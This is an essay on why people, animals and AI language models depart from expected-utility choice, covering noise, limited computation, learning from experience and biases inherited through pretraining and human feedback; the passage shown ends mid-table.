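They start from how people estimate quantities. When people judge the number of dots in a cloud without counting, the spread of their answers grows in proportion to the number of dots. Researchers have found the same when people estimate the prices of products, even though they originally learned those prices as exact figures. Both results fit a mental scale on which 10 and 20 are as easy to tell apart as 100 and 200. Khaw and colleagues therefore assume that the mind represents an amount X as a reading

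r = log X + noise

where the noise has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation ν. The person also has a prior, meaning a sense of which amounts are usual. In the prior, the logarithm of an amount has standard deviation σ. The best estimate combines the reading with the prior and gives the reading a weight of

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²).

The noisier a person's reading of an amount, the more she should pull her estimate towards the usual amount. Pulling two estimates towards the same point brings them closer together, so a prize X typically seems only (X/C)^β times as large as a guaranteed sum C, when it is really X/C times as large. Without noise, β is 1 and she trusts the reading completely.

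In an experiment from 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay five cents for an even chance of some prize. Khaw and colleagues show that σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07 fit one participant's answers reasonably well, which makes β about 0.93. A prize of ten cents is twice the price, but to this person it typically seems 2^0.93 = 1.91 times the price. Half of 1.91 is 0.95, so a fair gamble looks about 5% worse than keeping the money. The noise differs from one occasion to the next, so she sometimes accepts anyway. Putting different levels of noise into the same formulas gives:

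| Noise (ν) | How often she pays 5 cents for an even chance of 10 | Prize at which she accepts half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 40% | 10.1 cents |
| 0.07 | 31% | 10.5 cents |
| 0.14 | 16% | 12.2 cents |

The person in this model doesn't dislike risk. She makes as much money on average as her noisy impressions allow. Her caution stays the same in percentage terms when the stakes are tiny, which a utility curve can't easily explain because any smooth curve is almost straight over a few cents. The economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that a curve bent enough to make someone refuse small favourable bets would also make her refuse extremely good ones whenever the possible loss was moderate.

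If noise causes both caution and randomness, people whose choices vary more between occasions should also be more cautious. Khaw and colleagues found this pattern, and a replication confirmed it. Other researchers found that people became more cautious when they had to do a second mental task at the same time. A fixed dislike of risk would not explain either result.

The basic model assumes that people know the probability exactly. Under that assumption it predicts caution at every probability, so it can't explain why people overpay for a small chance of a prize. Khaw and colleagues also consider a version in which people's impression of the probability is imprecise. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, they use such a model to account for how the prices people put on lotteries vary with the probability and with whether the lottery involves a gain or a loss.

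The noise enters only when people judge by impression, which matters for AI. Nobody choosing between $20 and $22 takes the $20 by mistake, and Khaw and colleagues grant that numerate adults can calculate an expected value exactly if they take enough care.

### Lottery patterns without lotteries

If people misjudge gambles because the calculation is difficult, they should make similar mistakes in equally difficult problems that involve no risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, the participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea called a mirror, the participant received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50, so there was only one correct value whatever the participant's attitude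 to risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. Their lottery valuations showed the familiar four-part pattern, which includes overvaluing small chances of a gain. By Oprea's measure, the pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the anomalies strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Theories based on attitudes to risk predict the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants fit that prediction.

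Oprea suggests that people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem. Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the reason, since using four boxes in place of 100 changed little. When he tested students and paid them five times as much, the four-part pattern was weaker in both lotteries and mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Resource rationality predicts a change in this direction, but the students may have differed from the online participants in more than pay.

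Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the experiment had confused people. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other quarter largely valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

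Confusion could produce the four-part pattern by itself. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will usually overvalue a mirror with ten full boxes, which is worth $2.50, and undervalue one with 90, which is worth $22.50. Choices between two options don't have this problem, because random answers push the result towards 50:50. When George Wu, one of the critics, ran a study using such choices, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

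Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the critics' result depends on their use of the median. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of mirrors still departed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts in every task he examined. About three-quarters of individual valuation errors were in the same direction, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors were still correlated. He adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants received corrections.

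Both sides' figures can be correct. Suppose 60 out of 100 people value the ten-box mirror at $2.50, and the other 40 answer at random, averaging $12.50. The median is then $2.50 and the mean is $6.50. Only the careless answers raise the mean above $2.50, and most of them would err in the direction of prospect theory. So we can't conclude from the mean and the direction of the errors that people share a systematic way of misjudging value. Simonsohn makes a similar point about the correlation, since a person who answers carelessly about lotteries will probably also answer carelessly about mirrors.

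The best evidence on this dispute comes from *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), which reports newer experiments with more than 4,000 people. The researchers tried to prevent confusion by stressing that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and they checked whether each participant understood each task. When people were not confused, their aversion to small risks remained strong in the risky tasks but shrank sharply in the riskless ones. The same was true of the common-ratio effect, in which dividing both probabilities by the same number changes people's preference. However, many participants who passed the checks still made objectively poor choices in riskless tasks, so a person can understand a problem and still fail to work it out.

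Limited computation therefore probably causes some of the human pattern and much of its randomness, but Oprea's experiment does not show that it causes most of the pattern. The rest could be a real attitude to risk, which more computation would not remove.

### What this predicts about AI

If a human failure comes from limited computation, it should shrink when an AI system uses more computation on the same problem, and return when the problem becomes too large for the computation available. In the noise model, for example, the extra prize a person demands falls to zero as ν falls to zero.

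Calculating the expected value of a gamble with two outcomes takes only a couple of multiplications, but even these may not be trivial for a language model without a calculator. A conversational model, which developers tune for dialogue, may answer "A" or "B" at once, using only the computation that produces that one letter. Developers train a reasoning model to work through a problem in text before it answers. Each line it writes adds computation and records a result that later lines can use.

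More computation should make a system better at pursuing its goals, but doesn't determine what those goals are. A system with a sharply concave utility curve should become more consistently averse to risk as it computes more. Its errors should shrink, but it won't necessarily come to maximise average winnings.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same choices to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. The choices came from three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the odds were stated or had to be inferred from a list of past payoffs. They also varied whether the models had to explain their choices. Each model answered each version ten times. Ge and colleagues calculated how closely each model's choice frequencies across all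 versions matched those of an expected-value maximiser.

The leading reasoning models in the study (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value maximiser. For the leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5, and for people it was 0.14. Reasoning models hardly ever changed their choice when the two options swapped places, but conversational models often did. An agent would do this if it settled on an option without evaluating both, but also if it simply favoured a position on the page. People were less sensitive than the conversational models to the order of the options and to whether the payoffs were gains or losses.

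The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two differ in many ways. Ge and colleagues therefore compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models, whose weights anyone can download. For each version, they estimated a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably it picked whichever option a fitted curve valued more. Zero means choosing at random, and they capped the parameter at 1,000. These are the estimates for gains:

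| Model | Type | Stated odds | Past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reasoning | 1,000 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | conversational | 56 | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | reasoning | 726 | 668 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | conversational | 215 | 4.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the odds were stated, every reasoning version was far more decisive than its conversational counterpart. This fits the prediction, but the versions also differ in what they were trained on. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning makes the main difference. Such training may teach a model how to calculate, which would be a gain in computation, or it may only teach the model that questions about gambles are exercises in expected value.

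The lists of past payoffs test whether failures return when the problem gets harder, since a model has to count the outcomes before it can multiply. All the leading models behaved less like an expected-value maximiser when they had lists instead of odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more, and the conversational models changed a great deal. Most of the open reasoning models also changed a lot, though the larger ones changed less than the smaller ones. The small Qwen mathematics model fell from 1,000 to 7, as one would expect if it no longer had enough computation for the task.

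Olmo-3-7B-Think, by contrast, remained fully decisive with lists, but the curve that best fits its choices distorts both payoffs and probabilities. Noise can't explain a deviation that a model repeats almost every time, so the cause must be something else, such as a consistent shortcut or a misleading list.

A list of sampled payoffs can misrepresent a gamble's odds. In Ge and colleagues' illustration, a gamble with a 70% chance of $100 produces a list in which $100 appears 15 times out of 20. If the alternative is a certain $72, an expected-value maximiser that knows the odds takes the $72, because the gamble is worth $70. One that sees only the list reasonably estimates the gamble's worth at $75 and takes the gamble. Neither has miscalculated. Many models also came closer to the expected-value maximiser with lists of 100 payoffs than with lists of 20. A longer list takes more counting but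 gives a better estimate of the odds, which suggests that small samples cause part of the models' departure from expected value. Unlike the models, people came closer to expected value with lists than with stated odds, an instance of the wider difference between choices from description and choices from experience.

Most conversational models came closer to the expected-value maximiser when they had to justify their choice in one sentence, but a longer mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. This also complicates the prediction, because if any additional text counted as useful computation, the longer explanation should have helped more. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without training in mathematical reasoning may just become wordier when asked for mathematics.

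### Switching the thinking on and off

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with their thinking mode on and off, which comes closer to varying computation alone. They also tested the four axioms directly. Some questions gave the model a clear goal. Others let it form its own preferences and checked only whether they were coherent, so a risk-averse model could get a perfect score.

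Models from several families satisfied the axioms more often with thinking on. Tak and colleagues did not estimate utility curves for models with thinking off because they considered those models too inconsistent. The improvement in satisfying the axioms is better evidence for the prediction than a high correlation with an expected-value maximiser, because the axioms test coherence without assuming any attitude to risk.

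Qwen-3-4B, a small model, was then examined in more detail with thinking on. When choosing between a certain sum and a gamble, it switched abruptly from one to the other at about the point where their expected values were equal. The probability weights implied by its choices were close to the stated probabilities, and its utility curve for gains was almost straight. It showed little sign of loss aversion in gambles with an equally likely gain and loss. This was its default pattern, though instructions to act out an emotion or direct changes to its internal activity could disturb it.

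When offered one bet with a known 50% chance of winning and another with an unknown chance, the model still usually took the known one. This counts against Naudé's suggestion that choosing AI agents would automatically screen out the human dislike of unknown odds.

More computation would probably not remove this preference. If the model has no reason to think the unknown mixture better or worse than even, both bets have the same expected value, and further calculation would not show either to be better. For the same reason, the preference may not be a mistake. An agent that is indifferent between two bets can take the known one every time without breaking any axiom. To show a violation, the experimenters would have to make the unknown bet slightly more valuable whichever outcome wins, and find that the model still refuses it. Tak and colleagues matched the bets in expected value, so their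 result shows a strong habit but does not show that the preference is incoherent. The habit probably has a cause other than limited computation, and human writing is an obvious candidate.

### Few gambles and a demanding benchmark

Ge and colleagues' results come from three pairs of gambles. They checked by resampling that the split between reasoning and conversational models was not due to chance variation in the answers, but this can't show that other gambles would produce the same split. They think the low figure for people, 0.14, probably reflects their choice of gambles, which bring out human departures from the model. The difference between that figure and the best models' figure of nearly 1 would probably be smaller on everyday choices.

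The models may also have recognised the kind of question. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles that resembled the classic ones, so a model could not just recall a published answer, but it could still recognise a textbook exercise. Language models have read many textbooks in which the right response to a question about two gambles is to calculate the expected values. A model could do this whenever a question looks like an exercise and choose differently when the gamble is embedded in a purchasing decision.

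Expected-value maximisation is too strict a benchmark for rationality. Someone with $10,000 in savings and logarithmic utility should refuse an even chance of losing $5,000 or gaining $6,000. The bet is worth $500 on average, but taking it is only as good for her as having about $8,900 for certain, which is less than she already has. Her refusal satisfies every axiom of expected utility theory, yet a comparison with an expected-value maximiser would count it as a failure. If an AI agent managed her savings, a correlation of 1 with that maximiser would be worrying, because the agent would accept bets that she should refuse.

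Fitting a curve to the choices does not solve the problem with so few gambles. In Ge and colleagues' main analysis, people's attitudes to risk and probability looked much like those of most models, but they differed in decisiveness. In their alternative analysis of the same choices, people were extremely risk-averse and severely distorted probabilities. Only the main analysis would support the view that people differ from reasoning models mostly in noise. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates. Giving language models Oprea's mirrors would be a cleaner test, because a mirror has one correct value whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

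None of these tasks is large enough to exhaust a strong model's computation, but planning problems can be. A plan with ten steps and ten options at each step has ten billion versions, so a program that checks a billion a second needs ten seconds to compare them all. With twenty steps, it needs about 3,000 years. Unless such a problem has structure that a system can exploit, any system has to use shortcuts, so failures of coherence should return on these problems even in systems that handle simple gambles perfectly.

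An AI's failures from limited computation may not resemble people's. In the noise model, people's caution comes from a mental scale for quantities, which a program that does exact arithmetic doesn't need. In Ge and colleagues' study, the conversational models became more like people when they were given lists instead of odds, but across all versions of the task, no leading model had a correlation with people above 0.42.

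## Failures caused by learning from experience

An agent that calculates perfectly can still choose badly if it has to learn what its options are worth by trying them. It sees only a sample of each option's possible outcomes, and its own choices determine that sample. Both problems could affect an AI system that learns as it works, since neither depends on having a human brain.

### Giving up too soon

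Someone who tries a restaurant on an unusually bad night and never goes back won't learn that the food is normally excellent. If she had gone on an unusually good night, she would have returned and soon corrected her opinion. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* attributes the bias to this asymmetry, in which learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. The bias arises even if they only try an option less often instead of avoiding it completely.

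Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that learning from experience can turn learners against risky and unfamiliar options. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, even a cold one.

For example, a learner might choose repeatedly between a safe option that always gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives 3 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. The learner always picks the option with the higher estimated reward, then moves that estimate halfway towards the reward it received. Its first estimate for the risky option is 1.5, the correct average.

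| Round | Risky option pays | Learner picks | Learner's estimate of risky option | Estimate if it saw every payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3 | risky | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | risky | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0 | risky | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3 | safe | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 3 | safe | 0.56 | 2.39 |
| 6 | 0 | safe | 0.56 | 1.20 |

After round 3 the learner never tries the risky option again, so its estimate stays at 0.56. A learner that also saw the payoffs it missed would return to the risky option in round 5. Under these rules, a learner that sees only the payoffs it receives will permanently stop choosing the risky option after a zero in the first round or two zeros in a row later. Only about 9% of such learners would still be choosing it after ten rounds.

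Most real learners sometimes try the option that looks worse. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, use a standard model of this:

new estimate = old estimate + α·(payoff − old estimate)

P(risky) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·d))

where d is the estimate for the risky option minus the estimate for the safe one. The learning rate α sets how far one payoff moves the estimate, and β sets how strongly the learner favours whatever looks better. In their task the safe option pays 1, while the risky one pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. In the long run, the learner comes to prefer the safe option if α(β + 1) is greater than 2. With α at 0.5, that happens once β passes 3, which still leaves a lot of exploration. If the learner's estimates were exactly right, a β of 3 would have it choosing the worse option 18%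 of the time.

None of these learners dislikes risk. The one in the table always takes the option with the higher expected payoff, given what it believes, so it doesn't violate the axioms. But an economist who saw only its choices would probably conclude that it had a sharply curved utility function. It can also be reasonable for the learner to give up on an option that looks bad, because it expects each further try to earn less than the alternative. Even a learner with the best possible policy for exploring can end up preferring a sure thing to an equally good gamble.

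The bias can also go the other way. If an option usually yields slightly more than the safe one but occasionally causes a large loss, a learner will overvalue it until the first such loss.

### Rare events in small samples

In experiments, people choose differently when they learn about risks from experience than when they read the odds, a difference called the description–experience gap. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) gives the example of a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people take the certain loss when they read the odds, but most take the gamble when they learn about the two options by drawing sample payoffs from each. People choose as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read descriptions, as prospect theory predicts, and too little when they learn from experience.

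Small samples could produce much of this even if nobody misjudged anything. Suppose each person draws five payoffs from the gamble. The chance of never seeing the loss is 0.9^5, or 59%. If everyone then chooses the option with the better average in their own sample, 59% will gamble, although the gamble loses 3.2 on average and the alternative loses only 3.

In the meta-analysis that Hertwig and Wulff cite, choice percentages differed between the two ways of learning by 18.7 points when one option was safe and by 7 points when both were risky. Participants in those studies could sample for free before making one real choice. In studies where every draw counted, the gaps were 22.7 and 7.9 points. The hot stove effect should be stronger in these studies, because a bad draw lowers the participant's payoff. The small difference suggests that the hot stove effect adds only a little to the gap,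 assuming that the two groups of studies used similar gambles.

A more direct test is to show people what they would have got from the option they didn't choose. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, one option got better or worse partway through. When people saw only their own payoffs, they chose the best option 67% of the time after a change for the worse but only 44% after a change for the better, which they could easily miss. When they saw both payoffs, the figures were 64% and 52%. So missing information accounts for about half of the difference, and people were slow to notice that an option had improved even when they could see its payoffs.

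### Values that depend on the alternatives

The second mechanism concerns how a learner records experience. Nerve cells have a maximum firing rate, so a brain that used one fixed scale for both the price of a coffee and the price of a house would blur small differences. One solution is to record each value relative to the others nearby.

There are several theories of how this works. Under range adaptation, an amount x gets a score of

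(x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

so $18 scores 1 next to $15 but 0 next to $24. Under divisive normalisation, the brain divides each option's value by the total for all the options. Two options worth 10 and 8 then score 0.56 and 0.44. If we add a third worth 6, the first two score 0.42 and 0.33. They are now closer together, so a noisy chooser will mix them up more often.

In decision by sampling, a theory from the psychologist Neil Stewart and his colleagues, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a handful of others that come to mind and counting how many it beats. Most of us come across small sums more often than large ones, so going from $10 to $20 passes more remembered amounts than going from $1,010 to $1,020. This produces prospect theory's curved value function, even though the person has no scale and only judges which of two amounts is bigger. *Learning Explanation of Prospect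 Theory* explains the same curve with a learner who treats extreme observations as less reliable in order to make accurate predictions.

Relative coding is a more serious problem for the expected-utility model than the hot stove effect, which distorts only beliefs. Under relative coding, adding a third option can change the chooser's preference between the first two, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. As a result, there may be no single utility function that fits the chooser's choices.

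### Monkeys, slime moulds and worms

If these failures come from problems that any learner faces, species that have never seen money should share some of them. In the best-known case, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos reported in 2006 that capuchin monkeys trading tokens for food responded sensibly to price changes but also showed loss aversion. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes the first test. One trader showed the monkey one piece of apple and added a second half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the first trader.

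In a later test, one trader always showed the monkeys one piece and gave them one, while the other always showed them two and gave them one. The monkeys chose the first trader 79% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business*. Chen and his colleagues suggested that such biases may be innate rather than learned.

Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and people and attributed the original results to delay instead. A trader who has to remove a piece of apple takes longer to hand over the rest, so a monkey that only wanted its food sooner would make the same choices. This is a good objection, because the loss and the wait always came together in the original design. Later work found other human-like biases in capuchins, including a reluctance to trade away food they already had. But *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like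 pricing effects* reports that they lack at least one human bias.

Loss aversion in capuchins would rule out explanations of the bias that rely on language, money or human culture. It wouldn't show that the bias is innate, because monkeys are close relatives of ours and also learn from experience.

Species more distant from humans are more informative. Slime moulds are single-celled organisms with no neurons. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered starved slime moulds a choice of foods. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the slime moulds chose their favourite food much more often when a third food, worse than the other two, was also available. Marketers exploit this decoy effect in people by adding an unattractive product to make another one look good.

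The worm *C. elegans* violates transitivity. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, worms preferred the first of three odours to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The experimenters traced this to interactions within single sensory neurons, so the worm's circular preferences arise without anything resembling human thought.

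Other species pass the same tests. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that males ranked females from different genetic lines in a consistent order and had more offspring when they followed it. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of *Temnothorax* ants choosing a nest are in some situations immune to the decoy effect seen in slime moulds. Much depends on the species and the task, so a general tendency to compare options can't be the whole explanation. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* warns that animals may also seem inconsistent when only their circumstances have changed. For example, an animal can reasonably make different choices when it is hungry and when it is full.

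### When circular choices are the best ones

Some inconsistent choices are not mistakes at all. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in 2007 that an animal whose choices maximise its fitness can violate transitivity. A later paper by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston made a similar argument about food that takes different amounts of time to eat. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains it with a property developer who renovates one house at a time. We can add some numbers, supposing that no other houses will come up this year:

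| House | Profit | Time to renovate | Stays on the market for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 6 months | 3 months |
| B | $20,000 | 6 months | 1 month |
| C | $10,000 | 2 months | 1 month |

If A and B are for sale, she should buy A, because whichever she buys, the other will be gone when she finishes. If B and C are for sale, she should buy B for the same reason. But if A and C are for sale, she should buy C, finish it in two months and then buy A, earning $40,000 in total. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and earns as much as possible every time.

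Her choices are no longer circular if we describe the last one as "C now and A later". So an observer who finds circular choices in an animal or an AI agent should first check whether each choice affects which options are available later. If it does, trying to exploit the apparent inconsistency may fail.

### Risk aversion in evolved learners

The biologist Leslie Real offered bumblebees blue flowers that always held 2 microlitres of nectar and yellow flowers, a third of which held 6 microlitres and the rest none. The average was the same, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to the blue flowers. The usual explanation is that bees have a curved utility function for nectar.

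*Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (Niv, Joel and colleagues, 2002) tested a simpler explanation with simulated bees. Each bee had a small neural network with no utility curve, and a genome of 28 numbers set the network's structure and how it learned. In each of 500 generations, the bees that collected the most nectar over 100 trials were the most likely to breed. The better flower changed colour partway through each bee's life, so a bee could do well only by learning. Five of the ten runs produced bees that learned successfully.

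When Niv and colleagues tested 200 of these bees on two flower types with the same average amount of nectar, the bees preferred the one that always gave nectar. This may have been because the constant flower had also been the better one while they evolved. To test this, the researchers evolved new bees in a world where every flower of a given type held the same amount. These bees also avoided the risky flower, though they had never encountered one before.

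The cause was fast learning. The evolved learning rate was about 0.8, so one empty flower erased most of the reward a bee expected from that colour. As an extreme case, suppose a bee remembers only its last visit to each colour and goes to the colour it remembers as better 90% of the time. In Real's experiment, this bee would remember yellow as empty about 95% of the time, and 86% of its visits would be to blue flowers. The close match with the real bees is partly luck, since the 90% is arbitrary, but the example shows that the pattern doesn't require any dislike of risk.

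Niv and colleagues also proved that, in this kind of task, any learning rate above zero produces some risk aversion and higher rates produce more. A designer could reduce the risk aversion by lowering the rate, but the agent would then adapt more slowly to change. In the bees' task, a slow learner would have kept visiting the wrong flowers long after the switch. A small wheeled robot running the same learning rules was also risk averse.

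### Language models at the slot machines

Language models can learn from a record of past payoffs within a conversation, without any change to their weights. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) used this ability to test for relative coding in Llama 2, Mixtral and two GPT models. The models played slot machines described in text in five tasks.

One task had eight machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After each choice, the prompt listed what both machines in the pair had paid. After 60 rounds, the models also had to choose between machines from different pairs. A learner that knows the averages will pick the $21 machine over the $18 one, but a learner that remembers only which machine was better in its pair will pick the $18 one.

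In choices between a machine that was the better of its pair and one that was the worse of its pair, an ideal agent would take the better-of-pair machine 62.5% of the time. The models took it 72% of the time. When the prompt also stated in each round which machine had paid more, they took it 93% of the time, and three of the four models strongly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one. Across the five tasks, these added comparisons raised the models' accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the final test from 77% to 73%. The bias toward options that were the better of their pair was statistically significant in two tasks without the comparisons and in four with them.

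Hayes and colleagues described the models' behaviour with a formula that they adapted from research on people:

value = (1 − ω)·(absolute score) + ω·(relative score)

The absolute score is a payoff's position within the range of all payoffs so far, and the relative score is its position within the current round. In the task with eight machines, the absolute scores of the $18 and $21 machines are about 0.14 and 0.29, while their relative scores are 1 and 0. The $18 machine scores higher overall whenever ω is above 1/8. The average estimate of ω over all tasks was 0.11 without the comparisons and 0.26 with them. Even 0.26 is too low to put the $18 machine above the $33 machine, which would take an ω of about 0.42, so either some models in some tasks were much more biased than the average or the formula is incomplete.

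It is less clear that the bias had the same cause in the models as in people. People have to remember past payoffs, and their nerve cells respond over a limited range, but the models were given the whole record and could have averaged it. Greater size did not prevent the bias, since GPT-4 was the most biased of the four models overall. In a version with only two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in one of 57 attempts. Tuning for chat was not the cause either, because Gemma-7B, which had no such tuning, showed the same bias when the prompt included comparisons.

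The instructions may matter more than any of this, because they told the models to name a machine without explaining why, which left no room to work out averages. In the team's earlier study, *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), asking models to estimate the payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from limited computation, and reasoning models should show much less of it. Hayes and colleagues ran their experiments in March and April 2024, before developers had released any reasoning models.

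The experiment showed the models both payoffs in every round, so it could not produce the hot stove effect. Neither could the lists of past payoffs that Ge and colleagues used. They contrast their lists with a 2025 study by Horowitz and Plonsky, which used repeated choice to examine the description–experience gap in language models. Repeated choice can reveal the hot stove effect only if the model is never shown the payoff of the option it did not choose.

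Hayes and colleagues did find that a model's estimate moved about three times as far when a payoff confirmed the model's apparent belief as when a payoff contradicted that belief. This would make the effect worse, because a model with a low estimate of an option would be slow to raise it, even with good evidence in the prompt.

### When AI agents would share these failures

An AI agent that orders parts for a factory and keeps notes on suppliers may never again use a supplier that delivers late the first time, so its notes will never show that the delay was a fluke. The hot stove effect requires only that an agent learn from the results of its own choices, rarely try anything that looks worse, and react strongly to single events. Reinforcement learning can meet these conditions during training, because a system that stops trying an action early on gets no more data about it.

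Making the agent explore more would help, but it has drawbacks. As Denrell and March point out, slower or less precise learning makes a learner less likely to abandon a good option after early bad luck, but also more likely to stick with a bad one. Exploration can also do more harm when each trial is a shipment or a patient than when it is a pull on a simulated slot machine.

Using stored data is often better than placing another order, because records from other buyers could show how a supplier usually performs. Many copies of an agent can also pool what they learn, but this can backfire if every copy reads the same note about one late delivery and drops the supplier at once. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's work on groups of people suggests that moderate copying is better. In their simulations, some copying of other people's choices kept learners trying a risky option that was worth trying, but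 heavy copying combined with a strong tendency to follow the majority sometimes led to worse choices. Their experiments with 585 people broadly fitted the model.

Relative coding does little harm, and may even help, as long as an agent only compares the same options with each other. It causes problems when the agent has to choose between the best option in a poor group and the worst in a good one. Asking the agent to estimate each option's payoff before choosing should help, as should mixing the groups during learning.

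An agent that is told the odds doesn't need to learn them by sampling, provided that someone knows them and the agent can do the arithmetic. For rare disasters, telling the agent the odds may be the only safe remedy. If an action causes a disaster once in 10,000 uses on average, an agent has an even chance of trying it 6,900 times without seeing one, and it could learn about the disaster from more exploration only by causing it.

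## Failures inherited from human text and human raters

A language model can pick up people's habits in making choices without sharing the causes of those habits. For example, it has no savings to lose, but it learns to write from people who do. Their habits are reflected in the text, and some of those habits may also affect the people who later rate the model's answers.

### From people's writing to a model's choices

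Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Suppose the collection includes 100 stories in which a character chooses between a certain $500 and a 50% chance of $1,000, and 80 of the characters take the $500. A model that predicts these stories well will give the $500 a probability of about 80%. If a user later asks the model itself to choose, it will probably take the $500 too, even if nothing in it resembles a dislike of risk.

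Developers then tune the model. In instruction tuning, they continue training on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

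π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the untuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the answer's reward. β sets how strongly tuning favours reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under this formula, a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. Suppose raters prefer a cautious answer to a bold one in 60% of comparisons. In a reward model, the difference between two answers' rewards usually represents the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the untuned model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives the cautious one 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10.

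Human raters have habits that can bias their judgements of text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests that people are more likely to believe confident statements, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for collecting people's preferences between models, says that an answer's opening words can also sway raters. The paper attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgement, which makes them harder to remove than careless errors. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that raters favour familiar text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds that a reward model may amplify a modest bias in its training data.

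All of this evidence is about how people judge prose. It does not show that raters reward loss aversion or any other failure of the expected-utility model, so it is plausible but unproven that AI models inherit these failures from raters.

### Sixteen questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind between models and people. They took 16 questions that psychologists had used to expose human biases and put each one 100 times to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each company they chose a large model and a smaller one from 2023 or 2024, plus an older model.

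Six of the questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues classed a response as rational, as human-like if it repeated the usual human departure from rationality, or as other. For the preference questions, the large recent models gave human-like responses this often:

| Tendency tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
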